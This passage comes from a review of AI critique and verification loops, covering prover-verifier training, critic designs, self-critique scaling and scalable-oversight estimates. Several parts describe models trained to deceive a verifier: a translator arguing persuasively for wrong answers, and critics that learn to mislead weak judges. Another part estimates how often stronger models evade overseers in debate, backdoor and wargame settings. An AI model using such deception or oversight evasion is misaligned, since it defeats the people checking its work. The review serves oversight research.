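Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by separating the two jobs. They train a solver to get right answers, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that the verifier can check, while keeping the solver's final answer. In its deceptive role, the translator is given the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier trains on both kinds of text, including examples from earlier rounds so that it can still detect earlier deceptions.

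They used Llama-2-7B as solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. On 1,024 grade-school problems, accuracy was:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only to be right | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained to be right and convincing | 22.3% |

The high accuracy of the solver and translator follows almost directly from the design, since the translator is penalised whenever it changes the solver's answer. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. Their single prover also lost far more accuracy than the one from Kirchner and colleagues. They suggest that this kind of prover may lose accuracy because it cannot reason before writing its proof, so combining the two goals may not be the only cause of the tax.

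The translator's reward also has a weakness, because it favours more convincing translations even when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee score each translation by how convincing the verifier finds it compared with others of the same solution. Suppose two of four translations are one standard deviation below the average and two are one above. If the solver's answer is right, their rewards are −2, −2, +1 and +1. If it is wrong, they are −2, −2, −1 and −1, so the more convincing translations still get the higher reward. Since the solver is wrong on 43% of problems, a user would depend on the verifier to reject many well-presented wrong answers. The evidence that the verifier improves is that the deceptive translator needed more training steps to fool it in the second round than in the first.

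### Matching the critic to the available check

An adversarial critic is most suitable when a validator can check each objection. If the validator can check only the finished answer, for example by running tests on a revised program, a cooperative critic rewarded for better revisions is more suitable.

Without a validator, the choice depends on whether the judge is strong enough to accept most right answers despite persuasive objections, as measured by the test described earlier. A strong judge may become weak when the generator improves, so the builder should repeat the test with each new generator.

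With a strong judge, a builder can start with an untrained critic, which takes less compute. If that isn't enough, the builder can train an adversarial critic with a word limit, as Kenton and colleagues did. An adversarial reward mainly teaches the critic to mislead the judge when the judge is weak, so it is safer to train a cooperative critic on answers with known labels, possibly including deceptive ones, and to stop training it before the judge starts using it.

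Without a validator or labelled examples to test a judge with, a builder can't tell whether a critic's reward reflects quality, so it is better not to train on that reward. An untrained cooperative critic can still give suggestions to a person, who decides which to accept.

| Available check | Suitable critic | Likely failure | Sign of that failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator that can check each objection | Adversarial, trained alongside the generator | The critic keeps raising the same few kinds of fault, or exploits the validator's mistakes | Successful objections become less varied, or people find that more of them are wrong |
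| Validator that can check only the finished answer | Cooperative, rewarded for better revisions | The critic solves the task and the generator copies it | More critiques contain a complete answer, and removing those answers makes the revisions much worse |
| Strong judge | Untrained at first, then adversarial with a word limit | The critic learns to object to right answers | On a labelled sample, the judge rejects more right answers while the critic's reward rises |
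| Weak judge | Cooperative, trained on labelled answers and then frozen | The judge repeats the critic's mistakes | The judge usually agrees with the critic even when the critic is wrong |
| None | Untrained and cooperative, advising a person | Revisions follow the critic's preferences or lose necessary content | Readers who don't know which version is which prefer the draft as often as the revision |

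## Whether critique improves as models become more capable

Developers replace the models in a critique loop when stronger ones appear, so a builder needs to know whether a stronger model also makes a better critic. That could mean any of four things:

- It finds more faults in a fixed set of answers.
- It finds the faults in its own answers, which are also getting better.
- It can put into words the faults that it detects.
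- It gives advice that an unchanged partner can use.

A more capable model can detect more of the errors in a fixed set of answers without detecting a larger share of its own. Suppose a small model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong and detects 20 of its errors. A larger model detects 35 of the same 50 errors, which raises the detection rate on those answers from 40% to 70%. The larger model makes only 20 errors of its own, but they are subtler and it detects 8 of them, so its detection rate on its own answers is also 40%. It leaves fewer errors undetected than the small model, 12 instead of 30, but only because its first answers are better.

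Detecting a fault may not be enough either. A critic may flag the median function from earlier as wrong without pointing out that it fails on lists of even length. Or it may recommend a complete redesign to a generator that can make only small repairs.

### Larger critics find more faults in a fixed set of answers

In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave critics of different sizes the same 3,000 answers to judge, all written by Google's PaLM-2 models. The answers were split equally among solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, short programs, and answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. To make the judging hard, the researchers favoured wrong answers that the models gave often and faulty programs that passed most of their tests.

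In one problem, razors cost $4 for a pack of four, the second pack is free, and the customer has a $2 coupon. The answer included the price of both packs and came to 75 cents per razor. The largest PaLM-2 model corrected this by counting the second pack as free, which brings the total to $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each.

Small and medium-sized models did about as well as guessing on all three sets. Only the largest PaLM-2 clearly beat chance on the mathematics and TruthfulQA answers, but on programs it was right just 54% of the time. The critics had to judge the programs without running them, which Luo and colleagues note is often hard even for expert engineers. The researchers scored only the final verdict, so a critic could get credit for rejecting a wrong answer for the wrong reason.

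Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a checking model can improve a generator's output. The generator writes 128 answers to each question, the checker scores each one, and a filter discards those with low scores. The generation-verification gap is then

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the answers kept} - \text{accuracy of all the answers}$$

If 60% of all the answers are right and 66% of those that pass the filter are right, the gap is 6 points.

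Larger checkers produced larger gaps when the generator was held fixed. Larger generators produced smaller gaps for a given checker, because their errors were harder to detect. These effects oppose each other when a builder upgrades both models. Testing both the old and new critics on answers from both the old and new generators would separate the effects. Even a critic that finds more faults may add little if it is no better than the judge, as Elasky and colleagues found.

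### A benchmark on which weak models seem to criticise well

A newer result appears to show that critique hardly depends on capability. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on mathematics that people might struggle to mark. Each model wrote and answered one question in each of 44 fields. The other models looked for faults in each answer, and a question stayed in the benchmark only if its answer survived. Those models then answered the question themselves, and the model that wrote it criticised their answers. Models judged the criticisms, and people with advanced degrees decided when the judges disagreed.

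A later analysis used GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting as the ground truth. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 marked each model's answers correct and how often it agreed with that model's critiques. The last column counts the model's answers, out of 44, that passed its own check but failed another model's.

| Model | Answers correct | Agreement with critiques | Own faulty answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
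| GPT-3.5 | 15.7% | 95.3% | 35 |
| Phi-4 | 31.5% | 92.4% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 88.3% | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5% | 91.9% | 9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.7% | 94.6% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 98.9% | 93.9% | 0 |

Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. GPT-3.5 answered few questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with GPT-3.5's critiques slightly more often than with GPT-5.2's.

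The agreement figures are weak evidence that critique improves as models become more capable. Each model criticised answers to its own questions, so a critic with easy cases could match the agreement of a better critic with hard ones.

The test was also almost entirely one-sided, as the F1 scores published with it reveal. F1 counts agreement on only one kind of verdict. If the critic and GPT-5.4 agree on a share $a$ of cases, and never agree on the opposite verdict, then

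$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

For GPT-3.5, this gives 2(0.953)/1.953, or 0.976, which matches the published figure. The other seven scores also fit the formula to within about 0.001. Nearly all the agreement was therefore on one kind of verdict, and a critic that always gave that verdict would have scored at least about as well. Such a test can't show that a critic both catches wrong answers and accepts correct ones.

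Using GPT-5.4 as the ground truth also causes a problem when comparing the strongest models. GPT-5.4 is much stronger than GPT-3.5, so most of its corrections of GPT-3.5 are probably sound. But the four strongest models disagree with it on only 1% to 3% of answers, and some of those disagreements may come from GPT-5.4's own mistakes. Any mistake it shares with the other models is not counted. Experts could check a sample of its judgments, or the researchers could plant known errors in a set of answers, give every critic the same set, and count how many errors each one finds.

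The human rulings support the narrower conclusion that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. When the researchers replaced the people who settled disputes with a single model, even GPT-3.5, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed. But the ranking can stay stable even when some rulings are wrong. In one case, GPT-3.5 ruled against a valid objection while explaining that the other side had conceded it.

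### Faults in a model's own answers

A critique loop often uses one model as both generator and critic, so its builder most needs to know whether the model can find its own mistakes. Saunders and colleagues studied this in 2022 by having five models of increasing capability write summaries and criticise them. The share of summaries in which people found no fault was under 15% for the weakest model and over 30% for the strongest.

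Faults in the larger models' summaries were harder for critics of any size to describe. The larger models were nevertheless more likely to write a helpful critique of their own work, even when only summaries with a fault already found by people were counted. The ability to criticise had therefore improved faster than the faults had become harder to describe.

The human judgments used here were imperfect. In the experiment on assistance described earlier, contractors without help found faults in 54% of the best model's summaries, compared with 78% for contractors who saw its critiques. Some summaries that seemed flawless probably had faults nobody noticed, and such faults may be more common in work from stronger models.

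Saunders and colleagues found the trend less consistent on their artificial tasks and had no strong reason to think it was fundamental. They also didn't know whether it would hold if both the generator and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

Luo and colleagues found the same improvement only in mathematics, where larger PaLM-2 models were better at judging their own solutions. Models of every size were poor at judging their own programs and TruthfulQA answers. The researchers suggest that many mathematical errors are slips that a model can detect by checking again. A wrong answer on TruthfulQA usually comes from a misconception the model has learned, which is still present when the model acts as critic.

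#### A larger share of a smaller opportunity

Song and colleagues measured how much a model gains from filtering its own answers. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so they also calculated a relative gap. For a single question, this is

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the answers kept} - \text{accuracy of all the answers}}{1 - \text{accuracy of all the answers}}$$

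Suppose filtering raises one model's accuracy from 40% to 46% and a stronger model's from 90% to 92%. The ordinary gap is smaller for the stronger model (2 points rather than 6), but the relative gap, which divides the gain by the improvement still available, is twice as large (0.20 rather than 0.10).

The researchers tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on mathematics. With some checking methods, including one in which the model reasons in writing and then gives a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. The researchers suspect that this relationship is linear, in which case every tenfold increase in computation would add the same amount to the relative gap, though the amount differs between families. The ordinary gap showed no similar trend.

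The smallest models gained nothing from nearly every method, even when they could solve some of the problems. Song and colleagues think useful checking requires a minimum ability to reason and follow instructions. The next table, from their comparison of checking methods in the Qwen2 family, shows ordinary gaps in percentage points, with cut-offs chosen to work well. In the last column, an answer had to pass all three checks.

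| Model size | Label as correct or incorrect | Reason, then answer yes or no | Reason, then score 1 to 10 | All three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.39 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 3.11 |
| 1.5B | 5.27 | 1.26 | 2.78 | 7.61 |
| 7B | 4.66 | 2.36 | 1.97 | 5.46 |
| 72B | 2.38 | 2.51 | 2.08 | 3.65 |

The 0.5B model gained almost nothing from the two methods that required written reasoning, while the 72B model gained at least two points from each. But the 1.5B model gained the most from all three checks combined. For a builder who wants higher accuracy, the ordinary gap is the more useful measure, since the relative gap can rise while the benefit shrinks.

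More capable models also didn't keep improving for longer. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen1.5 models over several rounds on answers that had passed the models' own filter. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7B to 72B. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models settled on wrong answers to some questions.

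#### What self-checking adds to a vote

Critique that improves on a single answer may not improve on a majority vote. Luo and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each grade-school mathematics problem and had the model discard those it judged wrong before the vote was taken. To save compute, they did this only on questions where the vote was close. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT, from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM-2 and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4. The gains didn't grow steadily with the model's accuracy, and using the extra compute to sample more answers for the vote might have worked just as well.

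*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that self-checking helps most when a model's answers are widely split. In those cases, self-checking chose the right answer more often than a majority vote, and its advantage peaked above 5 percentage points. The advantage was close to zero when agreement was moderate or high. Luo and colleagues had found that critics are least accurate on questions where the model is unsure. The two findings can both be true, because an unreliable check can still beat a vote that is even less reliable.

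The last column of the table from Marro and colleagues also covers models checking their own work. GPT-3.5 approved 35 of its own answers that other models then showed to be faulty, while the four strongest models approved no such answers. The strongest models might check themselves very well, or they might make few mistakes on questions they wrote themselves. They might also have made mistakes that no critic in the group could find.

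The researchers looked for mistakes that criticism had missed by comparing answers to the same question that had survived it. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in at most 0.4% of pairs from the four strongest models, compared with 14.5% to 18.3% of pairs involving GPT-3.5. This suggests that criticism had missed few of the strongest models' mistakes, but the comparison can't detect a mistake that all four make.

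### From detecting a fault to describing it

A model may detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues designed three measures to find out how often this happens. A model writes two answers to a question, and the researchers compare three quantities:

- $G$, for generating, is the average quality of a single answer.
- $D$, for detecting, is the quality of the answer chosen when the model rates how likely each one is to contain a flaw.
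- $C$, for critiquing, is the quality of the answer chosen when the model writes a critique of each one and people judge how serious the valid faults are.

The three gaps are the differences between them:

$$\text{GD gap} = D-G \qquad \text{GC gap} = C-G \qquad \text{CD gap} = D-C$$

Suppose each answer is independently right 60% of the time. A perfect choice between two answers would be right 84% of the time. If choosing by the model's ratings gives a right answer 75% of the time and choosing by its critiques gives one 70% of the time, the GD gap is 15 points, the GC gap is 10 and the CD gap is 5. The CD gap measures the accuracy lost because the model can't fully explain what its ratings reflect.

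On summaries, both ratings and critiques led to better choices than picking at random. The CD gap was also positive, and it stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Critiques improved with size but didn't catch up with detection, so larger models still seemed to detect faults that they didn't describe.

Among the artificial tasks, the CD gap was positive for a logic task that required finding values to satisfy a list of conditions. It was negative for six-digit addition and reading comprehension, meaning that critiques led to better choices than ratings did. The gap seemed to shrink with model size on most of these tasks but to grow on reading comprehension.

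A negative gap is possible because people discard a model's invalid critiques but don't correct its ratings. The model can therefore suggest a fault it isn't confident about, and a person will judge whether the fault is real. A positive gap can also be misleading. The researchers point out that a model might recognise the writing style of a contractor whose summaries often have faults, which would make its rating useful even if it hadn't noticed any particular fault.

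Later work shows that the problem persists in much stronger models, but not whether it is shrinking. In the proof tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 sometimes rejected an invalid proof without identifying the error, but this result covers only one model on one task. The models from 2022 had learned to write critiques only by imitating people, so rewarding critics for accurate explanations, as Shao and colleagues did, might narrow the gap more than making the models larger would.

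### Advice that an unchanged partner can use

Kim and colleagues tested whether larger critics help the same generator more. They used 1,000 writing tasks and varied the size of one model at a time. In one set of comparisons, a generator revised the same draft with advice from a smaller or a larger critic. In the other, a smaller or a larger generator revised the same draft using the same critique. None of the models had special training for these roles.

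The table shows how much scores on a ten-point scale changed when the larger model replaced the smaller one. "Adherence" is how fully the revision followed the critique.

| What changed | Rating of the critique | Adherence | Improvement over the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic from 8B to 32B, advising Qwen3-4B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Critic from 8B to 32B, advising Qwen3-8B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
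| Critic from 8B to 32B, advising Qwen3-32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Critic from 8B to 70B, advising Llama-3.2-3B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Critic from 8B to 70B, advising Llama-3.1-8B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Qwen generator from 4B to 32B | – | +1.30 | +0.38 |
| Qwen generator from 8B to 32B | – | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Llama generator from 3B to 70B | – | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Llama generator from 8B to 70B | – | +1.09 | +0.32 |

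Larger critics always wrote higher-rated critiques, but these barely improved the revisions. Using a larger generator improved them much more. Part of that improvement must come from the larger generator being a better writer, since it could probably have improved the draft without any critique. Its higher adherence scores suggest it also made better use of the critique.

One martial-arts story shows how better-rated advice can be less useful. The 8B critic suggested adding a former rival, connecting calligraphy with freedom and showing how the hero's journey affected society. The 8B generator made most of these changes. The 32B critic proposed redesigning the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue together. The generator added a few symbols and improved one exchange, but left the rival out of the climax.

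The larger critic's advice was rated higher (9.00 versus 8.33), but adherence fell from 8.75 to 3.50. Kim and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

Training a critic to work with its generator improved drafts more than using a larger critic did. Qwen3-8B's drafts improved by 1.49 points out of 100 when it revised them with advice from a 120B critic that had no such training, just over half the improvement from an 8B critic trained with TAISCORE. A developer who can't replace the generator may therefore gain more from training a small critic than from paying for a large one.

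A stronger untrained critic can help more on other kinds of tasks. In programming experiments by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o's critiques helped the generator more than critiques from an untrained copy of the generator, though the generator may have copied code from GPT-4o's critiques. In tests by Polezhaev and colleagues, Kimi K3 also helped the small research agent, but less than a trained critic of the agent's size did.

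### When only the generator improves

A builder may also keep an old critic or judge while the generator gets stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied such mismatches in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, using games between an overseer and a model trying to get past it. They rated the models' strength with Elo scores, as in chess. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about 91% of games.

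They then estimated how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model checks a stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. For a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer, the estimated chance of success depended on the game:

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
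| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances of successful oversight fell further as the supervised system became stronger. Debate did best, but success about half the time would be far too low for a judge whose verdicts set a reward. The estimates come from curves fitted to particular games, so they may not apply to another loop. They are still a reason to retest an old critic whenever the generator changes, even if the critic performs as well as before on a fixed set of answers.

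### Whether checkable tasks explain the difference

Larger models may become better critics only where faults are easy to check, which would explain these results. The table compares the tasks.

| Task and source | How to confirm a fault | What the test measured | Were larger models better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Luo and colleagues | Repeat the calculation | Faults in fixed answers and in the model's own | Yes, though only the largest was clearly above chance on fixed answers |
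| Programs, Luo and colleagues | Run them, which the critics couldn't do | Faults in fixed answers and in the model's own | Hardly |
| TruthfulQA, Luo and colleagues | Look up the facts | Faults in fixed answers and in the model's own | Only the largest, and only on fixed answers |
| Trivia, Song and colleagues | Look up the facts | Faults in the model's own answers | No |
| Sudoku, Song and colleagues | Check each row, column and box | Faults in the model's own answers | Only the largest |
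| Summaries, Saunders and colleagues | Compare with the source text | Faults in the model's own answers, and whether it could describe them | Yes, but descriptions still lagged behind detection |
| Creative writing, Kim and colleagues | No definite check | Usefulness to an unchanged generator | Slightly |

Mathematics and creative writing fit the explanation, but Sudoku fits it poorly. Checking a completed four-by-four grid is much easier than solving one, and the instructions explained how to check. Yet Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from checking their own solutions. For the 72B model, filtering solutions this way raised accuracy from 8.8% to about 25.8%. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models hadn't learned to check Sudoku because they had seen few examples of it during pretraining, though they had seen many of checked mathematics.

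Larger models criticised their own summaries better, even though no simple test can settle whether a summary is good. The critic could compare the summary with its source text and point out something missing, whereas a critic of a trivia answer often has only the memory that produced the mistake. Having something to check against may matter more than whether the whole answer can be marked right or wrong.

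*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of generation-verification gap. A computational gap exists when checking takes less work than solving, as with Sudoku. A factual gap exists when a model recognises a fact that it can't recall. An aesthetic gap exists when it recognises good work that it couldn't produce.

To study the gap between recognising and producing correct facts, researchers taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. With more training, they usually learned to do both. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

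This is compatible with the trivia result from Song and colleagues, where checking improved accuracy by less than one point at every model size. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, while the trivia models could choose only among their own. A model may recognise "Paris" as the right answer when someone suggests it, but it can't choose "Paris" from its own answers if it never wrote it. In a critique loop, a second model with different knowledge could supply the missing candidate.

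The pattern also appeared in recent commercial models, including GPT-5.4. The models could neither recall nor recognise the right answer for events with little coverage, such as old lottery draws. With more coverage, they could recognise the answer but not recall it, and with enough coverage they could do both. A better-informed model therefore gains less from checking its own facts on familiar subjects, and any remaining benefit is on more obscure ones.

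Updated facts present a different problem. When the researchers retrained models with a new answer, the models gave that answer but accepted both it and the old one as correct. A critic that did this would approve an outdated claim. Looking the fact up in a current source would avoid that.
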